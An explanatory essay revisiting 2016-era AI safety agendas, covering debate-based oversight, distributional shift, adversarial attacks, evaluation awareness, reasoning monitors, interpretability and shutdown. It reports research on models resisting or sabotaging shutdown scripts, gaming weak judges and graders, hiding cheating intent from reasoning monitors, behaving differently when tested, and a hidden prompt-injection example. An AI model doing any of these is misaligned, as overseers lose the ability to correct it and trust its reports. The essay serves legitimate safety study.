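People can't read a debate about every output, so developers would like a cheaper model to do the judging. Carro and colleagues ran the same kind of test with AI judges and got mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, narrowly missing statistical significance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't help significantly. When similar judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

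Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. A stronger model solved programming problems or grid puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In their comparison, the adviser argued for its own answer, so it never had to defend something it considered false. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by lowering the share of wrong answers the judge approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the gain from a single critique.

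These results support the second assumption of Leike and colleagues, at least for tasks of this kind. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems were right 76 to 91 percent of the time when they judged a proposed answer. But debate failed in two of the five pairings, even though the models had this advantage in all five. For debate to work, the critic also had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's objection for itself. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent, and mostly summarized what each side had claimed. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

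The best format also depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge but did about 3 percent worse than debate with stronger judges, perhaps because they could learn something from the conflict.

A judge that works well on finished answers may still fail once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors. In the debate version,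 the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

At their best, the models reached 72.6 percent accuracy without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the correct answers themselves. Debate therefore recovered $(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6)$, or about 45 percent, of the accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge. Kenton and colleagues considered the stability more important than the higher peak. On a task without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

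The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. A length limit works against the judge's bias toward length, but it also stops the critic from explaining a complicated error.

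All of these judges were only somewhat weaker than the models they oversaw. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four games between an overseer and a stronger system to estimate how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. With a gap of 400 points, on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the overseer succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debate but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

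### Whether the 2016 problem survived

Scalable oversight was arguably the most durable problem in the three agendas. It didn't depend on robots, random exploration or an agent that starts with no knowledge, and its main remedy, a learned reward, reached ordinary products through preference training. Even the failures of human judgment fit the description by Amodei and colleagues quite well. They worried about replacing a careful inspection of an office with a check on whether the user seems happy on seeing it, and a thumbs-up is that kind of signal. The subjects who approved wrong answers had only a few minutes for each one, and might have caught more errors with a whole day.

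Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for a different problem from the one in *Concrete Problems*. Carro and colleagues define it as supervising systems more intelligent than humans, and *The Oversight Game* describes it as supervising systems whose abilities may exceed what evaluators can assess. Both cite *Concrete Problems*, but in that paper the office owner could accurately judge the cleaning robot's work in a few hours. An experiment that hides 90 percent of the rewards can show how well an agent copes without them, but not what happens if the visible 10 percent are wrong. Debate and recursive reward modeling came from later work that took this possibility more seriously.

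The case against this assumption seems stronger for the systems of 2026. More time would help a person who approved a faulty program after five minutes, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know which book a novel was copied from, or who can't follow an argument however long they study it. MIRI's informed oversight problem described these last two cases better in 2016, although MIRI had no working method for solving it. The methods that have made some progress since then add an opponent who knows where to look for flaws, but they still need the judge to check what the opponent points out.

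## The assumption that failures come from unfamiliar inputs and that tests reveal them

A human judge can only assess what a system has already done, so before releasing a system, its developer also needs some reason to expect good behavior on inputs that nobody has judged. The agendas proposed making systems reliable on inputs unlike the training data, and having people test the systems, monitor them and switch them off if something went wrong. This approach assumes that failures usually come from unfamiliar inputs, and that a system behaves in a test as it will in use.

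### Distributional shift

Amodei and colleagues wrote $p_0$ for the distribution of inputs in training, from which a developer typically has plenty of labeled examples, and $p^*$ for the distribution in use, from which there are few or none. They wanted a model to perform well on $p^*$ most of the time, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person. Some of them had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings mistranscribe noisy ones with high confidence. An agent controlling a power grid might likewise be wrongly confident that a region needed more electricity, and overload the grid.

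One classic approach starts from the covariate shift assumption,

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x).$$

This means the mix of inputs $x$ may change, but the right answer $y$ to any input doesn't. The developer can then give each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more.

Suppose a cleaning robot trains in 1,000 rooms, of which 900 are in factories and 100 are offices, but will spend 90 percent of its working life in offices. It makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of factory rooms and 30 percent of offices, so its error rate in training is 7.5 percent. Each office gets a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$ and each factory room a weight of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. The weighted error rate is

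$$0.9 \times 0.11 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 9 \times 30\% \approx 27.5\%,$$

which is the error rate to expect in use. The developer has predicted it without a single labeled example from the robot's new job.

The method breaks down as the two distributions separate. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted examples that $n$ weighted ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_x p^*(x)^2 / p_0(x)}.$$

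| Offices among the 1,000 training rooms | Weight of each office | Effective number of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 610 |
| 100 | 9 | 123 |
| 10 | 90 | 12 |
| 1 | 900 | 1.2 |

If the training data includes only one office, the estimate depends almost entirely on how the robot did there. The predicted error rate is 0.5 percent if it cleaned the office well and 90.5 percent if it didn't. If the data includes no offices, the weight can't be calculated, because that would require dividing by zero.

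Real inputs also differ in many ways at once, and the losses multiply. Suppose rooms have 20 independent features, each present in half of the training rooms and in 90 percent of the rooms in use. The sum in the formula is 1.64 for each feature, and $1.64^{20}$, or about 20,000, for all 20. A million training rooms are then about as useful as 50 rooms from actual use. A photograph has far more than 20 features, and nobody knows its probability under either distribution.

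The assumption can also fail. A half-full paper cup may be litter on a factory floor and someone's coffee in an office. If the two cups look the same, the same input has different right answers in the two places, and no weights can correct for that. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned that nobody can test the assumption without labels from $p^*$, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

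They also considered estimating only how often a model is wrong, which might be possible even where accurate predictions are not. Suppose two equally accurate classifiers answer yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently. If each is right with probability $a$, they agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement on 82 percent of questions implies 90 percent accuracy, and if agreement falls to 58 percent in a new setting, accuracy has fallen to 70 percent. The developer can calculate this without labels, but only if the mistakes are independent, and two networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

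*Concrete Problems* gave one short paragraph to a less mathematical option, which was to train a model on many different distributions and hope that if it worked on all of them, it would work on a new one. One of the paper's authors had found that this helped with speech recognition, and it is the option that developers went on to use.

### DeepMind's robustness and assurance headings

Ortega and Maini divided robustness into prevention and recovery. Prevention keeps a system out of trouble, for example by giving it safety margins or estimates of its own uncertainty. Recovery returns it to safety after a disturbance. In DeepMind's lava game, a bridge moves by one cell after training. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent could prevent failure by choosing the route that stays farthest from the lava it met in training, or recover by continually checking where the lava is and correcting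 its course.

*Safe Machine Learning*, which announced a 2019 ICLR workshop organized around the three headings, counted work done both before and during a system's operation as assurance. Ortega and Maini's examples of monitoring included behavioral tests and honeypots, which are tempting situations that operators set up to see whether a system will misbehave. A honeypot works only if the system mistakes it for a real situation.

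Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team for safe and robust AI, explained the thinking behind such tests in the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). An interviewer can judge a person from a few questions because the interviewer, also human, knows roughly how people think. That doesn't work with a neural network, which may label images very accurately and then call a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture. Kohli therefore wanted an automated adversary that would search for a system's worst failures before release, and eventually mathematical proofs that certain failures couldn't happen.

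The adversary improves on random testing. If a system fails on one input in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has only a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure, whereas a good search might find one quickly. But both kinds of testing rest on the assumption that the system will respond to the same request in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### What larger datasets fixed

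*Concrete Problems* had proposed training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset for its speech experiment. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, instead learned from 680,000 hours of audio collected from the internet, and it performed well on many kinds of recordings. On a well-known set of recorded audiobooks, it did about as well as a recognizer built for that set. On other datasets, it made about 55 percent fewer errors on average than that recognizer.

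Whisper did less well at signaling its own errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. These additions were more common in recordings with long pauses, and nothing in the text distinguished them from accurate transcription.

Image recognition shows a similar pattern. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, matched an older network on ordinary photographs, with about 76 percent accuracy for each. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60 percent and the older network 25 percent. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested several explanations and concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of the difference.

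Leike and colleagues deliberately excluded this solution from the lava game by training their agents on a single layout, because an agent with experience of many layouts wouldn't find the test layout unfamiliar. This was reasonable for a test of generalization, but product developers had no such restriction, and it was often cheaper for them to train a system on unusual inputs than to build one that could handle unfamiliar ones.

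Training on more varied data doesn't remove every distributional shift. Language models still encounter software released after their training data ends, and goal misgeneralization can persist even when that data is highly varied. But many of the failures that worried developers by 2026 didn't require unusual inputs. GPT-4o, for example, flattered people in everyday conversations, which were very similar to its training data.

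### Deliberate attacks

The robustness heading also covered adversarial inputs. *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICML tutorial on the same three areas, lists adversarial inputs and new data as the two things a robust system has to cope with. These are quite different problems, because better data lowers the average error, but an attacker looks for the inputs that still cause errors. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users may almost never find it, while someone looking for it may find it in an afternoon and publish it.

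According to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), 14 of the 35 papers accepted to the workshop were about adversarial examples. Most such work studied tiny changes to the pixels of an image. Ian Goodfellow, one of the first researchers to study adversarial examples, urged the workshop to consider other kinds of attack and to develop defenses that change during use. Attacks on language models support his advice. The attacker can write whatever text seems likely to work, and may not be the user, since an agent that reads a web page also reads anything a stranger has put there.

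Defenses have often been weaker than their own papers suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defenses for language models, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. The original tests had measured only how well each defense handled a fixed set of attacks that its designers already knew about.

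Attacks can still be made much harder. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found broad ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is useful protection against a casual attacker, but far from the guarantee that Kohli hoped for. CSET notes that aircraft engineers can show that a failure is extremely unlikely, and that machine learning has no similar method.

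Adversarial robustness was therefore a good choice of problem in 2018. The general lesson that a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works applied to later systems better than the research on small changes to images did.

### Models that recognize a test

DeepMind's researchers had already considered systems that behave differently when someone is watching. Leike and colleagues introduced one of their 2017 games, about an absent supervisor, with the worry that a capable agent could fake its way through tests and then change its behavior in use. They compared this to diesel cars from several manufacturers that produced lower emissions when they detected a test. However, they classed the game as a specification problem, and the 2018 work under the assurance heading still relied on behavioral tests.

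Leike and colleagues suggested two remedies. First, designers could penalize an agent when its actions depend on whether the supervisor is present. If the supervisor is present half the time and the agent takes a shortcut only when alone, its route reveals one bit of information about the supervisor's presence. If the agent always takes the same route, the route reveals nothing and there is no penalty. Second, designers could inspect the agent at random, so that it always had a reason to behave. In the game the agent could see whether the supervisor was there, so inspections would help only if designers hid that information.

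Current models can often tell whether they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

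Tests can still reveal misbehavior at these scores. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests, mistakes 20 percent of real conversations for tests, and misbehaves whenever it doesn't think it is being tested. It will misbehave in 80 percent of real conversations and 20 percent of tests, so the tests will understate the rate of misbehavior by a factor of four but still reveal it. A model that misbehaved only when it was almost certain it wasn't being tested would be much harder to catch. Li and colleagues also measured only the ability to recognize a test when asked, not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether the answer changes its behavior.

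In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research trained models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information, before doing anything else. Across a wide range of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But as Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* explains, the models also became more aware of being evaluated, which can suppress misbehavior in tests without changing a model's aims. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

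Later work by Apollo suggests that awareness affects behavior. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. He also described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader was checking for. By his figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being in a test 1 to 2 percent of the time, and experimental models trained by reinforcement learning did so 20.6 percent of the time. Such rates depend heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Apollo result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs.

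Not all the evidence agrees. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues suggesting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. This would explain some of the disagreement, since a study that measures only what a model says about tests could easily miss a change in its behavior.

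A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake. AISI could not rule out this explanation for GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. Either way, the test no longer measures how the model behaves in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned the evaluation too often for the results to be reliable.

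### Reading a model's reasoning

None of the three agendas anticipated that advanced systems would write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language. An Atari agent turned a screen of pixels into a joystick move, and its designers could see only numbers in between. A reasoning model may write several pages before it acts, and another model can check those pages for signs of trouble. In experiments OpenAI published in March 2025, a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of the model's attempts to cheat on programming tasks, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only its actions.

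The reports to an overseer in MIRI's informed oversight problem come closest to an exception, but nobody knew how to reward a system for making them informative. Written reasoning is informative without such a reward because the model uses it. If a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate steps, which are also useful to a monitor.

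This also makes written reasoning easy to lose as a way to monitor models. In the same OpenAI experiments, researchers penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often kept cheating. Reasoning can also become less readable if a network does more of the computation internally. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a mid-2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring.

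In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and significantly lower results than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI added that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It had found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, so it thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the explanation above, since a model is less free to leave out steps it needs.

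OpenAI also said that, across its alignment evaluations as a whole, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI's security exercise had found the opposite, but it covered only one type of task, so both findings could be true. Still, a developer that relies on good test results needs a way to check why a model did well, and the best available way had become less reliable for Astra.

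Press reports attributed part of Astra's efficiency to looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models did most of their reasoning where no human could read it. They were not necessarily worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

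### Interpretability

If a model's words become less informative, researchers can still try to read its internal activity. *Concrete Problems* mentioned this only briefly, in a list of related topics that also included privacy and fairness, where it described transparency as the problem of understanding what complicated machine learning systems are doing. Chris Olah, the paper's second author, was already working on that problem and spent the following decade on it. Interpretability isn't among MIRI's eight problems. Of the three agendas, DeepMind's gave it the most prominence, under monitoring. ICLR's workshop description presents it as a way to find out whether a system is working as intended even without a formal specification of what it should do.

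According to Krakovna's report on that 2019 workshop, only 5 of the 35 papers were about interpretability, but the main conclusion of a panel on overlaps between research areas was that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem.

One of the best recent results applies interpretability to models that recognize tests. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a language model to act differently in evaluations. They chose a harmless difference, adding a type of annotation to its computer code, so that they could easily see whether the model was treating a situation as a test. They then compared the network's internal activity on prompts that described a real user with its activity on prompts that described an evaluator. The average difference gave them a direction, $v$, in the space of the network's activations. They adjusted the activations $h$ while the model was working,

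$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With this adjustment, the model behaved during tests as it did in use, even when the prompt contained strong hints that it was in a test. Simply telling the model that it was in use didn't work as well.

This shows that a developer can sometimes restore the conditions that behavioral tests assume. But the researchers had built the model to have the problem, so they knew what to look for and could check whether the method had worked. A developer whose model had learned the distinction by itself would have neither advantage.

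Heidari and colleagues looked for the same signal in six openly available models that had received no special training. They used the same kind of prompts and found a direction in each model that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. A monitor that reads only a model's answers could miss most of what the network represents internally.

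The researchers have weaker evidence about what the signal means. The tests came from published benchmarks and the ordinary conversations from real users, and these differ in subject and style as well as purpose, so a network could separate them without representing the idea of being evaluated. When the researchers pushed activations toward the "test" side, some models' outputs mentioned evaluation more often, which suggests that the signal is related to that idea. This experiment required access to the networks' internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have.

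### Interruption and shutdown

The enforcement part of assurance depends on operators' ability to stop a system. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published the main theoretical result on this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted an agent that would neither seek nor avoid interruptions, and asked which learning methods would produce one.

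The answer depends on how an agent values its next situation, $s'$, after receiving reward $r$. Two standard methods adjust their estimates toward different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

$Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in situation $s'$. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes.

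Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from a yard, but half the time an operator turns it back at the gate and it earns nothing. If we ignore the discount, Sarsa learns that reaching the gate is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. If the robot can disable the operator's control but loses 2 points by doing so, it gets $10 - 2 = 8$, so it has a reason to disable it. Q-learning values the gate at 10 regardless of the interruptions, so the robot doesn't disable the control, since it would only lose 2 points.

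Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, provided the agent still explores enough, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The results of DeepMind's off-switch game fit the theory, although the game froze the agent in place instead of overriding its actions. Rainbow, which left the button alone, is related to Q-learning, while A2C learns from the actions it actually takes.

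The theorem is about whether interruptions distort what an agent learns, and it doesn't cover an agent that already understands what an interruption is. Leike and colleagues noted that the measure in their game could fail if an agent knew in advance whether someone would interrupt it. A language model's training data includes text about computers shutting down, and its instructions may mention an upcoming shutdown. Developers also usually train language models with policy gradients, and Orseau and Armstrong's result doesn't show that these methods are safe to interrupt without modification.

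In May 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, gave several models a series of simple math problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Sabotage was more common without that instruction. Palisade didn't interrupt the models often enough during the experiment for them to learn to avoid interruption, so the effect Orseau and Armstrong analyzed can't have been the cause.

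Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation for the sabotage than a drive for self-preservation. The models had been told to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that complying with the shutdown came first, the sabotage stopped. The model's written reasoning also suggested that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task.

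Palisade also tested clearer instructions and published the results in September 2025 as *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Clarity and emphasis made a large difference, which supports DeepMind's reply. But some models, including Grok 4, still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, and in some versions of the experiment they did so up to 97 percent of the time. Oddly, the models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

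Ambiguity therefore explains much of the behavior in these experiments, though probably not all of it. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because people often give ambiguous instructions, and an operator in an emergency may not have a chance to rephrase them. In Palisade's setup, the model could edit the shutdown script. Operators can avoid that weakness by keeping the switch outside the system's reach, as OpenAI could when it stopped the training run of 20 September 2026.

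## The assumption that harm comes from accidents by machines that act on their own

An off-switch doesn't protect people when the operator is the one doing harm, or when the harm comes from a conversation that nobody sees a reason to stop. The agendas of 2016 to 2018 contain little about such cases because they assume a machine that acts in the world and does something its designer didn't want.

*Concrete Problems* explicitly limited itself to accidents. Near the end, it listed other topics as urgent but outside its scope, including privacy, fairness, security and abuse. According to a footnote, security problems involve a criminal attacking somebody else's system, for example by fooling a face recognition program, while abuse involves a system the criminal controls, such as a "smart hacker" trained to break into websites. Amodei and colleagues gave abuse a single line, with a reference to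 an open letter about autonomous weapons.

MIRI's guiding question had a similar limit. Taylor and colleagues asked how to keep a system's behavior in line with its operators' interests, and a system that faithfully serves a criminal operator meets that standard. They also wanted systems to act "without posing risks to society at large", but none of their eight problems is about an operator with bad intentions. CSET's later brief kept the same boundary, describing AI safety as research into unintended behavior and setting aside questions such as how to train the people who operate a system.

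### Systems that only give advice

*Concrete Problems* argued that accidents would matter more as systems became more autonomous. Systems that only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people can't necessarily correct. The reasoning seems to be that a person can ignore bad advice before it causes harm. MIRI relied on a similar idea when it hoped to make systems safer by reducing their autonomy.

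People can sometimes filter out a machine's bad advice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a version of IBM's Watson that recommended cancer treatments. A Texas cancer center spent \$62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from learning from patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on actual patients before the program ended. Raji and Dobbe present this as a failure of scalable oversight, but the doctors also kept Watson's bad advice from reaching patients.

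Most people who talk to a language model lack the doctors' expertise and their reason to be suspicious. In its section on distributional shift, *Concrete Problems* gives the examples of a medical classifier that might confidently make a wrong diagnosis and a language model that might confidently produce offensive text. Less than three years later, OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors then worked, held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months. GPT-2 could only write text, but people might have used it to mass-produce misleading news and spam.

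There is now good evidence of how much a model can do with words alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading models, which the researchers had told to persuade by providing information. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic.

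The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

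| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (second experiment only) |

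The models seem to have won largely because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true.

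In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to talk at length with a stranger, which few voters would choose to do. But a typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, and a company can run that many copies of a model at once.

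Participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was wrong, which is the most troubling result for the idea of a human filter. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. A person who can't recognize bad advice offers little protection against it, so the distinction between advising and acting matters less than *Concrete Problems* supposed. It still matters somewhat, because an agent can delete a file without convincing anyone first.

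### Misuse

Persuasion isn't harmful in itself. A model that raises money for children could use the same skill to run a scam, and in both cases it would be doing what its operator asked.

Research on accidents is meant to close the gap between what an operator intends and what the system does. If the operator intends harm, closing that gap makes the system more harmful. Suppose a model has 10 million users, and one in 1,000 of them wants help with a crime. If the model does what people ask 20 percent of the time, it helps 2,000 of these users. If better training raises this to 80 percent, it helps 8,000, unless its developer also trains it to refuse such requests.

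Work by the economist Anton Korinek separates two problems. Direct alignment is about whether a system achieves its operator's goals, and social alignment is about how the system affects everyone else. Better engineering helps with direct alignment. Social alignment usually involves a conflict between one party's goals and those of a group, so it also requires rules for developers and operators, and someone to enforce them.

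Misuse is now central to the leading developers' safety frameworks, which base safeguards on what a model could help people do. One threshold in Anthropic's framework was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied the safeguards for this threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could not rule it out in Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model had it. The safeguards included stronger security against theft of the model and filters to block a narrow range of conversations about such weapons.

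Anthropic would have faced this decision even if Claude had followed every instruction perfectly. Some methods from accident research still helped with the safeguards. Developers use preference training to teach models to refuse, and research on adversarial inputs to test how easily someone can get around the refusals. But those methods can't determine which requests are dangerous, because that depends on what an attacker already has and which step is holding the attacker back.

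### Between accident and misuse

Many real failures don't fit either category well. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software didn't identify her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review drivers' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time but relied on the system too much.

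Both cars malfunctioned, so both crashes were accidents in the ordinary sense. But *Concrete Problems* sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, and Raji and Dobbe point out that in both cases people failed to use safety features that existed. Uber was testing its software on public roads because it wasn't finished, so some failure was to be expected. The break-ins that followed Anthropic's misconfigured security tests in 2026 had a similar mix of causes.

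In Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example, the company released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Subscribers sued over their privacy, and the company canceled a follow-up contest. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the records helped make recommendations more accurate, as the company wanted, but the subscribers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should not rest on "an assumption of benevolent designer intent".

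Later work has broadened the subject. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) traces real incidents to the system, its creators, its users or the society around them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) similarly pairs each harm in 1,331 incidents involving children with the main failure recorded alongside it, but doesn't claim that the failure caused the harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends remedies from older industries, such as senior safety staff, honest reviews after near misses, and incentives for employees who habitually find fault.

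Uber needed that kind of remedy at least as much as a better pedestrian detector. But machine learning researchers can run few experiments on company culture and the law. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, so they had good reason to leave most of this work to others, but their choice did not justify later readers in assuming that the technical part was the whole of AI safety.

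### One designer and one system

*Concrete Problems* describes a designer who has an objective in mind. A language model in use today may receive instructions from several parties. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on another company's model. The model's developer forbids the assistant to deceive people, the travel company tells it to promote certain hotels, and the user wants the cheapest room. The assistant then reads a hotel's web page, where the owner tells AI assistants in hidden text that every other hotel is full.

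Developers handle this by ranking whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document about how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above those of the company that deploys the model, and the company's above the user's. Text the model merely reads, such as a web page, has no authority by default. This deals with the hotel owner, if the model reliably identifies the source of what it reads. It doesn't settle how hard the assistant may push an expensive hotel on someone who asked for a cheap one, so a model could follow its instructions perfectly and still treat the user badly.

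*Concrete Problems* came closest to this issue in its discussion of side effects. Amodei and colleagues wrote that there is no need to avoid side effects that everyone likes, and that the real aim was to keep an agent from harming other people's interests. They called this a multi-agent approach, but the main method they cited for it had one agent help one person achieve that person's goals.

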